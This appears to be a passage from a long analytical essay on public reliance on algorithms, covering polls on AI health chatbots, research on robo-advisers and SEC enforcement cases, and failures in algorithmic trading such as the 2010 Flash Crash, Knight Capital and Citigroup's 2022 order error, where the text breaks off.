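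Speed is the most common reason people use AI for health information. In KFF's March poll, 65% of users said a major reason was that they wanted quick information or support, 41% that they wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% that they felt more comfortable researching in private. Only 18% said a major reason was that the information was as reliable as a provider's. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses chatbots to decide whether an ailment is worth taking time off for, when she would otherwise often wait and see.

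Fewer people use AI because of cost or lack of access, but these reasons are more common among poorer and younger users. About one user in five told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, rising to 32% among those with household incomes below $40,000. Among users under 30, 38% cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Raynes and Maese found a wider gap between the lowest and highest incomes. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

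The pattern for money is similar but weaker. Gallup sorted people by whether their finances supported the life they wanted. Among those who sought guidance, only 14% of the financially stressed had used a professional adviser, compared with 60% of the financially fulfilled. The stressed used AI somewhat more (21% against 15%), but they turned to family far more often than to AI. Morga points out that an adviser can be expensive while AI costs little or nothing. This may help explain why about a quarter of the youngest guidance-seekers had used AI, compared with only 7% of baby boomers.

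It can be sensible to use a source one only partly trusts. Asking a chatbot what a blood test measures takes little effort, and a patient who then sees her doctor can have a mistake corrected. In KFF's poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health. Mistakes are more dangerous for people who can't follow up, who often turned to AI because they had no doctor.

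People also share medical information with AI despite worrying about its privacy. In KFF's poll, 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results. Among all adults who had entered such information, 65% were concerned about its privacy. They may have decided that an explanation was worth the risk, or that the harm was too remote to matter when they wanted an answer quickly.

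### What people think they are being asked about

A question about "AI" can refer to a chatbot, a program that reads scans or a program that trades shares, and opinions about one may not carry over to another. In its survey on money, Gallup gave ChatGPT and Claude as examples of AI tools and listed robo-advisers as a separate source of guidance. Its figures for confidence in AI are therefore little guide to confidence in robo-advisers, and even less to confidence in the software that executes trades. Robo-advisers rebalance portfolios without asking the client to approve every trade, and 68% of Americans told YouGov they would never give AI that kind of freedom. Some of those people may use robo-advisers without thinking of them as AI.

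The way a survey describes AI can affect how many people say they trust it. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, assigned each at random to one of four kinds of AI, and asked how willing they were to trust it. Overall, 46% were willing. The figure was 52% for healthcare AI, 44% for generative AI (which includes chatbots), 42% for AI in hiring and promotion, and 45% for AI in general. Healthcare AI came first in 42 of the 47 countries, but respondents had read that it improves diagnosis and that doctors use it to inform their decisions. When YouGov asked Americans about AI in the health and personal care industry, only 23% trusted it. The two surveys also covered different countries, and trust is generally lower in rich ones (39% in advanced economies, 57% in emerging ones). Still, the doctor's role in the description probably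 raised trust, as it did in the experiments.

Many people also don't know when they are depending on an algorithm. In the June 2026 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 16% of adults said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were not sure. Some of the 37% are probably wrong, since a patient seldom sees what software a radiologist uses. Gillespie and colleagues found that 47% of people did not know that social media uses AI, although 90% used social media. Savers are probably no better informed about their pensions, though none of these polls asked about that. A pension fund's trades can pass through several algorithms without its members hearing of them.

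This is a serious problem for the first premise. Algorithmic trading and scan-reading software are two of the main examples of algorithms that the public supposedly trusts, but people have no attitude towards a system they don't know exists. They rely on it because they trust their hospital or pension fund, or because they have little choice. In Pew's survey, 53% of adults thought they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, and 72% considered it extremely or very important that providers tell them. The premise can still be true of the institutions, since hospitals and funds choose these systems knowingly. Their reasons would have to come from evidence about performance, which public polls don't provide.

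### Satisfied users and reliable systems

Users mostly like the health information they get from AI. In KFF's March poll, 92% of those who had used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, and 47% of users in Pew's survey found the information extremely or very helpful. But people usually ask because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a mistake. If a chatbot wrongly reassures a patient, she may be satisfied until she gets worse.

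In KFF's June poll, 56% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false in health information from AI, as were 69% of those who used it at least monthly. Regular users may have learned to recognise bad answers, or they may have grown used to answers that sound right. KFF did not test respondents' ability to tell true from false, so the poll can't show whether their confidence was justified.

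Falling trust is equally hard to interpret. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. They suggest that people had learned about AI's limitations from experience. If so, trust could have become better calibrated even if the systems were improving, because people may have expected too much at the start.

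The clearest evidence that relying on AI has consequences comes from the West Health-Gallup poll, in which 14% of recent users said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, but 14% of the 66 million users West Health (2026) counted is only about 9 million. Some of these people will have avoided an unnecessary appointment and others will have missed a diagnosis. To find out how many are in each group, researchers would have to follow them and compare them with similar people who saw a provider.

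## Robo-advice: how it works and what it does for investors

Robo-advisers provide better evidence than polls because researchers can track what happens to users' money. They are also one of the clearest cases of the public letting an algorithm make an important decision.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

*Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) describes how the US company Wealthfront built portfolios in 2015, when it employed no human advisers. A new client answered questions about her age, income and savings, and about what she would do in hypothetical situations. Software converted her answers into one of 20 risk scores, each with its own portfolio. All the portfolios drew on the same ten exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like shares. Four of the funds tracked share indices, four tracked bonds, and the other two covered property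 and commodities. A fund that tracks an index holds what is on a published list, so nobody has to choose its investments and it costs little to run.

The software then keeps the portfolio close to its target. Suppose a client has $10,000, with 51% in shares and the rest in bonds. If shares rise by 20% and bonds stay flat, she has $11,020, with 55.5% in shares, and she is taking more risk than she chose. To rebalance, the software sells about $500 of shares and buys bonds. Many people find this hard to do themselves because it means selling whatever has just done well.

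Vanguard's much larger service adds a human adviser, who explains the plan before the client signs up. After that, the software trades automatically. The service assigns each client to one of five risk schedules, reviews the holdings every quarter, and trades if they have moved too far from the target (Rossi and Utkus, 2024, *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*).

### How much to hold in shares

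Finance textbooks have a standard answer to the central question, often called the Merton share after the economist Robert Merton:

share in risky assets = (expected return − safe rate) / (risk aversion × variance)

Risk aversion measures how much a person dislikes uncertainty. A person with a risk aversion of 3 would give up about 1.5% of her wealth to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10%. Variance is the square of volatility, the typical size of yearly swings in returns. If shares are expected to return 5 percentage points a year more than a safe deposit and their volatility is 18%, this person would hold 0.05 / (3 × 0.18²), or about 51%, of her wealth in shares.

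The result looks more precise than it is. With a risk aversion of 2 the share rises to 77%, and with 5 it falls to 31%, so the advice depends heavily on how well a short questionnaire can measure a person's risk aversion. The expected return is just as uncertain. At 18% volatility, an average taken over 50 years still has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the measured advantage of shares is 5%, the true one could therefore be anywhere between roughly 0% and 10%, a range that would justify anything from holding almost no shares to holding nothing else. More computing power would not remove this uncertainty, because there is no data on future returns.

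Real services are often cruder than the textbook. In *What Drives Robo-Advice?*, Scherer and Lehner collected the recommendations that one of the largest US robo-advisers made to 151,200 imaginary investors, each with a different combination of answers. The client's goal and time horizon most influenced how much the service put into shares. The simple formula includes neither, although more elaborate theories can justify holding more shares over a longer period. Under those theories, investors should also offset the risks in the rest of their lives, so an oil worker, for instance, would own fewer oil shares. Scherer and Lehner found no such adjustment in the recommendations.

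Services also disagree with one another. For its *Robo-advice 2021 Report* (2021), the investors' group Better Finance sent mystery shoppers to 18 platforms in 11 countries. For the same older investor, some platforms suggested low-risk portfolios and others highly risky ones. These can't all have suited that investor, and a real client who visits only one platform wouldn't see the disagreement. She wouldn't learn much from the companies' explanations either. In 2023, for example, Vanguard told customers that its technology works "behind the scenes, all automatically."

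### A ten-week test of delegation

That quotation comes from *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026). The researchers built their own robo-adviser so that they would know exactly what it did. They recruited 1,000 people in the UK, estimated each person's risk aversion from a choice between five lotteries, and invited them to manage £50 of experimental money for ten weeks. Of these, 742 took part, and the researchers paid 100 participants, drawn at random, the final value of their portfolios.

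One group had no help. A second group received a recommended portfolio every week but had to make the trades themselves. For a third group, the algorithm made the trades unless the participant overrode it.

The market had four assets, and each week one of three equally likely outcomes determined their returns. One asset, which stood for cash, always lost 10%. Two risky assets each nearly tripled in one outcome and lost 90% in the other two, so a cautious investor should have held them in equal amounts. The fourth asset looked attractive because it gained 20% in two of the three outcomes, but a mixture of the other three did better in every outcome.

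| | No advice | Recommendation only | Automatic trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in the inferior fourth asset | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Rebalancing in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Balancing the two risky assets correctly | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Participants wholly in cash at the end | 38.7% | 25.2% | 0.4% |
| Average loss from imperfect choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

The last row uses certainty equivalents. A risky portfolio's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that an investor would find equally attractive. By this measure, automatic trading was worth £7.45 more than no advice, on a stake of £50. The recommendations alone were worth £4.63, and carrying them out automatically added £2.82.

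The £7.45 measures how much better the chosen risks were, judged in advance, given the preferences that the researchers inferred from one lottery choice. It was not profit, and because cash lost 10% a week, the average portfolio was worth only £19.22 at the end. The figures for cash are also less dramatic than they look. From the fourth week the algorithm itself kept 93% of the most cautious participants' money in cash, so moving the last 7% made little difference for them.

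More importantly, this robo-adviser had the exact odds, which no commercial service has, so anyone who followed its advice necessarily invested optimally, as Lambrecht and colleagues point out. Their experiment therefore measures what people lose by not delegating to an ideal adviser, but it can't show whether commercial robo-advisers are close to ideal.

It does show that some people will reject perfect advice. One participant, convinced that the inferior fourth asset was the best, wrote to the researchers: "I'll be overruling the bot from now on unless it changes its tune." People with automatic trading also strayed further from the algorithm's plan after a week in which every risky asset had lost money. The odds never changed, so these losses were no evidence against the plan. Similarly, people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments abandoned a good model after seeing it make a mistake.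 But the offer of a robo-adviser didn't deter or attract people at the start, since about 80% of each group signed up for the ten weeks.

### What happens to real investors

Outside the laboratory, people choose whether to use a robo-adviser, so users may differ from non-users. Someone who signs up may have already decided to sort out her finances and would have improved her portfolio without it. Researchers have tried to account for this self-selection in several ways, with varying success.

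In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied an Indian brokerage that phoned clients to promote a new tool. The tool calculated a better mix of shares for each client, who could then make all the trades with one click. The researchers compared clients who answered and used the tool with clients whom staff had called on the same day but not reached. The two groups should have been similar, because missing a call is largely a matter of luck. Some self-selection remains, though, since the first group contains only people who agreed to try the tool, while the second includes people who would have refused.

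The effects depended on what clients owned beforehand. D'Acunto and colleagues report that clients with fewer than five different shares spread their money more widely, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Those with more than ten different shares traded more and paid more in fees as a result, but did no better on average. In both groups, the tool reduced some common mistakes, such as selling winning shares too early and holding on to losing ones.

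Rossi and Utkus studied more than 55,000 Vanguard clients who had managed their own investments before joining the company's robo-advice service between 2015 and 2017. After they joined, the share of their wealth in index funds rose from 46% to 81%, the share in international funds rose from 11% to 31%, and the share in cash fell from 19% to 2%. Their Sharpe ratio, the return above the safe rate divided by volatility, improved by 16.1%. The improvement came entirely from lower risk, as expected returns fell slightly.

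Rossi and Utkus had no comparison group like the Indian one, so they call their results descriptive, not causal. They add that the algorithm chose the new portfolios by its own rules, so the client's mood on joining can hardly explain what it bought. This is a good argument about the portfolios but a weaker one about whether clients benefited, because nobody knows what they would have done otherwise. The average annual charge of clients' funds fell from 0.23% to 0.10%, but Vanguard's own fee was up to 0.30%, so most clients probably paid more in total than before. The time they saved, an average of six hours that Rossi and Utkus value at about $450 a year, made up for some of this.

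Vanguard's clients had a median of about $408,000 in their portfolios. Reher and Sokolinski studied people with much less. In July 2015 Wealthfront unexpectedly cut its minimum account size from $5,000 to $500. The share of its new clients from the second and third fifths of the US wealth distribution then roughly doubled. Before the cut, more than half of its clients from that group had started with exactly $5,000, which suggests the minimum had been holding them back. People in the poorest fifth stayed away even after the minimum fell to $500.

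Because the company chose the date, the cut is good evidence that cheaper access brings in new investors. The evidence that they benefit is less direct. Reher and Sokolinski compared 1,913 portfolios that people had built themselves with the ones Wealthfront would have given them, and put the differences into a model of lifetime saving and spending. In the model, new clients gained the equivalent of 0.8% of their lifetime consumption. Those over 55 gained 1.7% and those under 35 gained 0.6%, mainly because many of the young would soon have saved $5,000 anyway. Removing the benefit of better diversification from the model cut the gain by 70%.

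The people in this comparison had all looked for online financial advice. Jonathan Reuter, an economist who discussed an earlier draft, warned in *Discussion of "Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management"* (2022) about extrapolating from such a self-selected sample. Reher and Sokolinski think less sophisticated investors would gain even more because they make bigger mistakes. This is plausible but untested.

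### Whether the algorithm needs the last word

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) studies a robo-advice service that a large French asset manager introduced in 2017 for employees' savings plans. The software proposes a portfolio and emails the investor when their holdings have drifted too far from it, but the investor decides whether to act. By November 2018, the asset manager had made the service available to 646,884 employees, and 14,635 of them (2.3%) had subscribed.

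For comparison, Bianchi and Brière used people who had begun the sign-up process and then dropped out. Both groups had shown interest, so interest alone can't explain the results, although people who decline after seeing a proposal may be warier of risk than those who accept. Subscribers' returns after fees rose by about 2.6% a year relative to the comparison group. Around half of the increase came from the way they rebalanced over time. Bianchi and Brière attribute it to greater exposure to the standard risks that markets tend to reward, so it was not a free gain. (Brière works for Amundi, the company whose records they used. Rossi and Utkus also had ties to the company they studied.)

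Bianchi and Brière then calculated that automatic rebalancing would have earned subscribers only about 0.025% a year more, which is less than €9 on the average account. By contrast, automatic trading did much better than recommendations in the ten-week experiment because an asset there could nearly triple or lose 90% of its value in a week, so a participant who forgot to rebalance soon held a very different portfolio. Ordinary funds change value much more slowly, so an investor who acts a month late loses little.

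The argument from precedent needs evidence that algorithms do well when they act alone, but investors in the French plans got nearly all the benefit, on average, while keeping the final decision. However, they were much less likely to follow the alerts when markets fell, in late 2018 and again in February and March 2020. Bianchi notes in *Do robots make us better investors?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2025) that this is when disciplined rebalancing matters most. Automation may therefore be worth more to an investor who panics than the average suggests.

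### Trust and the human voice

A human adviser can also stop investors from panicking. Lambrecht and colleagues mention the theory in *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) that clients trust a money manager much as patients trust a doctor, and that they are willing to take more risk the more they trust the manager. On this view, a manager with no skill at picking investments can still be useful, because nervous clients who would otherwise stay in cash earn the higher returns of shares. The theory also implies that a trusted manager can charge for this reassurance or lead clients into risks that don't suit them.

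Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion: Theory and Evidence from Robo-Advice*, tested the effect of human contact at Vanguard. The company assigns new clients to whichever human advisers have room, so the match is close to random. The advisers explain the service and answer questions, but the algorithm manages the money. Greig and colleagues rated each adviser by how many of their other clients had stayed. In normal markets, clients of high-retention advisers were about 23% less likely to quit than clients of low-retention advisers, and having a high-retention adviser mattered especially when markets were in turmoil.

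The human adviser can't change the algorithm's returns, so clients with the same algorithm were more or less willing to rely on it depending on which adviser they happened to talk to. The better advisers may have corrected false fears, bringing trust closer to what the system deserved. Or they may just have been more persuasive, which could also keep clients in a poor service. Greig and colleagues note that their model allows for both explanations.

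Reher and Sokolinski reach a different view of what investors want. Their model reproduces the influx of new clients to Wealthfront from the quality of its portfolios alone, without assuming that anyone was paying for peace of mind. Both findings can be true because the companies attract different people. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) notes that Vanguard distinguishes its service from Wealthfront's by offering access to human experts. Investors who want reassurance therefore have good reason to choose Vanguard over Wealthfront, whose clients had already decided to do without it.

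### How the services make money

Lambrecht and colleagues estimate the robo-advice industry's assets at close to $2 trillion in 2025. Such totals depend heavily on what counts as a robo-adviser. For example, Vanguard's service held $115 billion in early 2019, more than all its competitors combined, but all its clients also had a human adviser. Large totals are evidence that investors rely on these services, but not that the advice is good.

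Robo-advice remains a difficult business despite its growth. Wikipedia's *Robo-advisor* lists several large firms that have left it in recent years. Goldman Sachs sold its service to Betterment in 2024, JPMorgan discontinued its own, and UBS announced that it would close one. Any company that serves small savers will find it hard to make money from fees alone. In 2015, Wealthfront charged 0.25% a year on accounts of $10,000 or more, so a client with $20,000 brought in $50. It charged nothing on smaller accounts. Such a company must attract a great many clients, sell them something else, or earn money from their portfolios in a way they are less likely to notice.

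Charles Schwab, one of the largest US brokers, launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in 2015 and advertised that it charged no advisory fee and had no hidden fees. The service kept between 6% and 29.4% of each portfolio in cash. Schwab's own bank lent out this cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, said in *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) that Schwab told clients a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk.

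If 15% of a client's portfolio sits in cash that would have earned 4% a year more elsewhere, the client loses 0.6% of the portfolio a year (0.15 × 4%), more than twice Wealthfront's fee. On a $50,000 portfolio that would otherwise grow at 5% a year, the loss is about $14,400 over 20 years. A cautious client would lose less on each dollar of cash, because that money would otherwise have gone mostly into bonds. Unlike an advisory fee, this loss does not appear on the client's statement.

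The SEC's charges covered March 2015 to November 2018. In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay clients $187 million, about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty. They neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed to hire an independent consultant to review what they told clients about the service. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's head of enforcement, said that the amount of cash had really depended on how much money the company wanted to make.

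Schwab defended the service in a statement quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*. The company said that it had designed the service to give competitive returns in different market environments and to help clients through volatile periods, and that it had addressed the SEC's concerns years earlier. Cash does cushion a fall in the market, so the first part of this defence has some merit, but it doesn't explain why Schwab failed to tell clients about the cost that its own analyses had found. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022) reports that a judge dismissed a class action by clients over the same product six days before the settlement.

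The SEC's account doesn't suggest that Schwab's software malfunctioned. The software did what its designers intended, but the design served the company and built a conflict of interest into every client's portfolio. A test of whether the software carried out its instructions correctly would have found nothing wrong. Clients could have seen the cash in their accounts, but they would have needed Schwab's internal analyses to see that it was excessive, and only a regulator could demand those. The SEC penalized Schwab seven years after the product's launch.

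In other cases the software fell short of what the company had promised. In 2018 Wealthfront paid $250,000 to settle SEC charges that it had told clients it would monitor their accounts for trades that can cancel a tax benefit, but had not done so. In 2023 Betterment paid $9 million over a similar tax service. The SEC found that coding errors and undisclosed limits on the software had cost more than 25,000 accounts about $4 million in potential tax savings. Clients could hardly have detected these failures either, because an account that misses a tax saving looks the same as one that had nothing to save.

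### Why the record does not cover chatbots

People who want cheap financial advice today may well ask a general chatbot, and Gallup found that roughly one US adult in seven had done so. Most of the evidence on robo-advice does not apply to these chatbots, because the studies above tested systems that could do very little.

Wealthfront's software could recommend 20 portfolios, all of them diversified. A regulator could review them all in an afternoon, and the software's worst possible mistake was to give a client the wrong one. Two clients who gave the same answers received the same portfolio. A chatbot can recommend a diversified fund, a single share or a loan to buy cryptocurrency, and its answer can change with the wording of the question or between attempts. A favourable result from one chatbot conversation is therefore weak evidence about another.

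A chatbot's advice also depends on what the user thinks to mention. If she asks which funds to buy and leaves out her credit-card debt, it may suggest sensible funds when she would do better to repay the debt first. But a good chatbot might ask about debts, and it could take account of an unstable job or a sick parent, circumstances of the kind that Scherer and Lehner found a large robo-adviser ignoring. Chatbots could therefore turn out to be better advisers than the older systems. The robo-advice studies can't settle whether they are, because none of them tested software that holds a conversation.

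Users must usually carry out a chatbot's advice themselves. In the ten-week experiment, people who had to act on recommendations rebalanced correctly less than half as often as those whose algorithm traded for them, even though the recommendations were perfect. The French investors did much better with advice alone, but they received an alert whenever their portfolios drifted, and a chatbot that only responds to questions sends no alerts. A chatbot that can trade in the user's brokerage account removes this difficulty, but it also carries out its own mistakes. A general chatbot also may not be bound by the legal duties of a registered adviser. Those duties helped bring Schwab's conduct to light.

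Some of the benefit might still carry over to chatbots. Robo-advisers helped clients largely by moving them out of cash and a handful of shares and into low-fee, diversified funds. A chatbot that reliably gave the same advice would probably help the same people. To test this, researchers could describe the same client to a chatbot many times in different words and check how often it recommends high-fee products, concentrated bets or more risk than the client can bear. They would then need to give real savers access at random and follow their accounts through at least one bad market, since that is when the French investors stopped following the advice.

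## Algorithmic trading: how it works, what it improved and how it fails

When a robo-adviser rebalances a portfolio, it sends orders to a market where software does most of the trading. Clients choose the robo-adviser but not the programs on the other side of its trades, and few know those programs exist. Clients could still have good reason to rely on them if the programs make trading cheaper and working safeguards limit the harm when one fails.

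### How an order reaches the market

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A small one might look like this:

| Shares wanted | Price | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|
| | $20.03 | 6,000 |
| | $20.02 | 4,000 |
| 3,000 | $20.00 | |
| 5,000 | $19.99 | |
| 8,000 | $19.98 | |

The gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, here 2 cents, is called the spread. Exchanges commonly fill the best-priced offers first and, among offers at the same price, the earliest. Somebody who sells 10,000 shares at once therefore gets $20.00 for the first 3,000, $19.99 for the next 5,000 and $19.98 for the last 2,000. A much larger sell order would use up all the offers to buy and push the price down a long way.

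Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 200,000 shares. Its broker gives the order to an execution algorithm, which splits it into small pieces and sells them over the day. A common type aims for the day's volume-weighted average price (VWAP):

VWAP = sum of (price × shares traded at that price) / total shares traded

To get close to this average, the algorithm sells more when the market is busier. If a tenth of the day's trading usually happens in the first half hour, it sells 20,000 of the fund's shares then, a few hundred at a time. Traders call the fund's full order the parent order and each piece a child order. A program called a router sends each child order to an exchange that has buyers at a good price.

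The buyer is often a market maker, a firm whose software offers to buy and sell at the same time. It might buy 300 shares from the fund at $20.00, sell them a second later at $20.02, and make $6. If the price drops before it can sell, it loses money, so it holds few shares at any moment and constantly revises its offers. The fund can sell even when no other investor wants to buy, and it pays for this through the spread.

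### Cheaper trading and the race for speed

*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) tested whether such software makes trading cheaper. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best prices automatically instead of having staff update them, which let algorithms react faster. The exchange made the change for a few companies' shares at a time, so the researchers could compare shares with and without it. Algorithmic trading narrowed the spreads on large companies' shares, mainly because market makers lost less to better-informed traders. The effect on smaller companies' shares was unclear. The researchers warned that the benefit might not hold in a turbulent market, because prices were generally rising in the period they studied.

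Speed also lets traders profit at a market maker's expense. Suppose news makes the share in the example worth $20.10 while the market maker's offer to sell at $20.02 is still in the book. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, other firms send messages to accept it, and the exchange acts on whichever arrives first. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, call this "stale quote sniping". They found a pattern consistent with it in US futures trading, where prices tended to rise in the second after the fastest traders had bought.

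Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using London Stock Exchange records that included messages from the traders who lost. Shares in a typical large company had about one race a minute, usually lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Each was worth very little, but market makers widen their spreads to cover their losses, so all investors pay for the races. The researchers estimated that trading would cost investors 17% less without them.

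The two studies are compatible, because automation can have made trading cheaper than it was under human market makers and still left it more expensive than it needs to be. Algorithmic trading has therefore usually served ordinary savers well, though most of this evidence comes from days when nothing went badly wrong.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, share prices had been falling all day and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. These contracts, called E-minis, follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trade electronically in Chicago. The official account of what followed is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission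 (CFTC), the US futures regulator.

The company's execution algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts had just traded, it would sell 900, and if 50,000 had, 4,500. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy, but that afternoon high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought contracts from the fund and then passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume without adding lasting demand, so the algorithm sold faster.

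Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account that traded E-minis that week, more than 15,000. They classed the 16 most active middlemen as high-frequency traders and found that together these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on that day or the three days before. Slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The high-frequency traders didn't change their behaviour when prices fell. They had never been willing to hold more than a small fraction of what the fund wanted to sell, and no rule obliged them to. Shortly before the lowest point, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further.

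By 2:45:28 p.m. the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount that morning. The price had fallen nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, as it does automatically when stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, are about to trigger one another and move the price too far. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarted with an auction. Prices began to recover almost immediately.

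The fall had meanwhile spread to shares, because traders who bought the cheap futures were selling shares to balance their risk. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, testified that share markets had no similar pause, so shares kept falling after futures had stopped. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing is consistent with its explanation. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how trading firms' own safety thresholds led them to withdraw, which protected each firm but left the market with even fewer buyers.

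Some sell orders then reached "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that market makers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and returned to almost $40 within four minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those securities' 2:40 prices.

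Most prices had recovered by shortly after 3 p.m., and exchanges later cancelled the trades that were at least 60% off. An investor whose stop order had sold her shares at half price generally could not get the sale cancelled. The fund company suffered too. In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen find that such an event can be extremely costly for a large seller that relies on buyers in a single market.

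### The dispute over what caused the crash

In 2015 the US government also accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, of contributing to the crash. He had been "spoofing", or placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to make other traders expect prices to fall. According to Hedgeweek, a court order found that his program's orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell E-minis on the day of the crash. The regulator, the CFTC, announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) that he had admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book and would pay more than $38 million.

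A third paper, *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash. His orders added to the imbalance, but at prices well away from the market, where imbalances had almost no relationship with later price movements. The regulators' original account fitted the data better. The timing also counts against his orders as the trigger, since he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., about two minutes before the steepest fall began.

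His admission doesn't contradict this, because he admitted to unbalancing the order book, not to causing the crash. But Aldrich and colleagues could not rule out that some algorithms were tracking the distant orders and withdrew because of them. The firms that ran those algorithms have not published their rules, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without Sarao's orders to see whether the crash would still have happened.

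Menkveld and Yueshen suggest a different weakness, in the trading that links markets. Normally, if the same asset is cheaper on one exchange than on another, traders buy it on the first and sell it on the second until the prices match. INSEAD Knowledge, describing their study, reports that prices stopped matching just before the crash and that the shares in which this happened first were the first to crash. A seller in one market could then no longer reach buyers in the others. This may explain why the fall was so steep, though the fund's order could still have triggered it.

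Even the cause of the recovery is uncertain. Most accounts credit the five-second pause, but Aldrich and colleagues found another possible explanation. Reports of some trades arrived later and later as prices fell, so traders may have been looking at old prices without knowing it. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data service began to label these reports as late, and the recovery started straight afterwards. They call this finding preliminary, and the delay may only have been a symptom of heavy trading.

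By all of these accounts, most of the programs did what their designers intended. Testing the fund's algorithm on an ordinary day would have revealed no fault, because the danger came from how it interacted with other programs when buyers were scarce. A trading program's record of reliability therefore depends on the conditions in which it was used, including the other programs in the market.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

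The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the failure at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight's router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody checked whether the function still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the switch that had activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the firm's eight servers when copying the new software, and nobody checked the work.

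When the market opened on 1 August, the switch started Power Peg on the eighth server. Because its counter was gone, Power Peg kept sending child orders long after each parent order was complete. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades and left Knight with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on the emails. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any system that could stop orders. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new software from the seven working servers, which then began running Power Peg too. The losses ended only when staff stopped the router.

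Knight's owners bore most of the cost, and the firm merged with a competitor the following year. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty, in what SEC (2013) called its first case under the "market access rule". This rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders beyond the firm's financial limits. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, and its chief executive had signed a certificate about them five months before the failure. An investor who relied on the rule would therefore have been relying on a safeguard that did not work at one of the country's biggest brokers.

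On 2 May 2022, a London trader at the bank Citigroup who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed the amount into the wrong box and created an order for $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The screen listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader dismissed every warning that could be dismissed. Controls that the trader could not override blocked $255 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to a VWAP algorithm.

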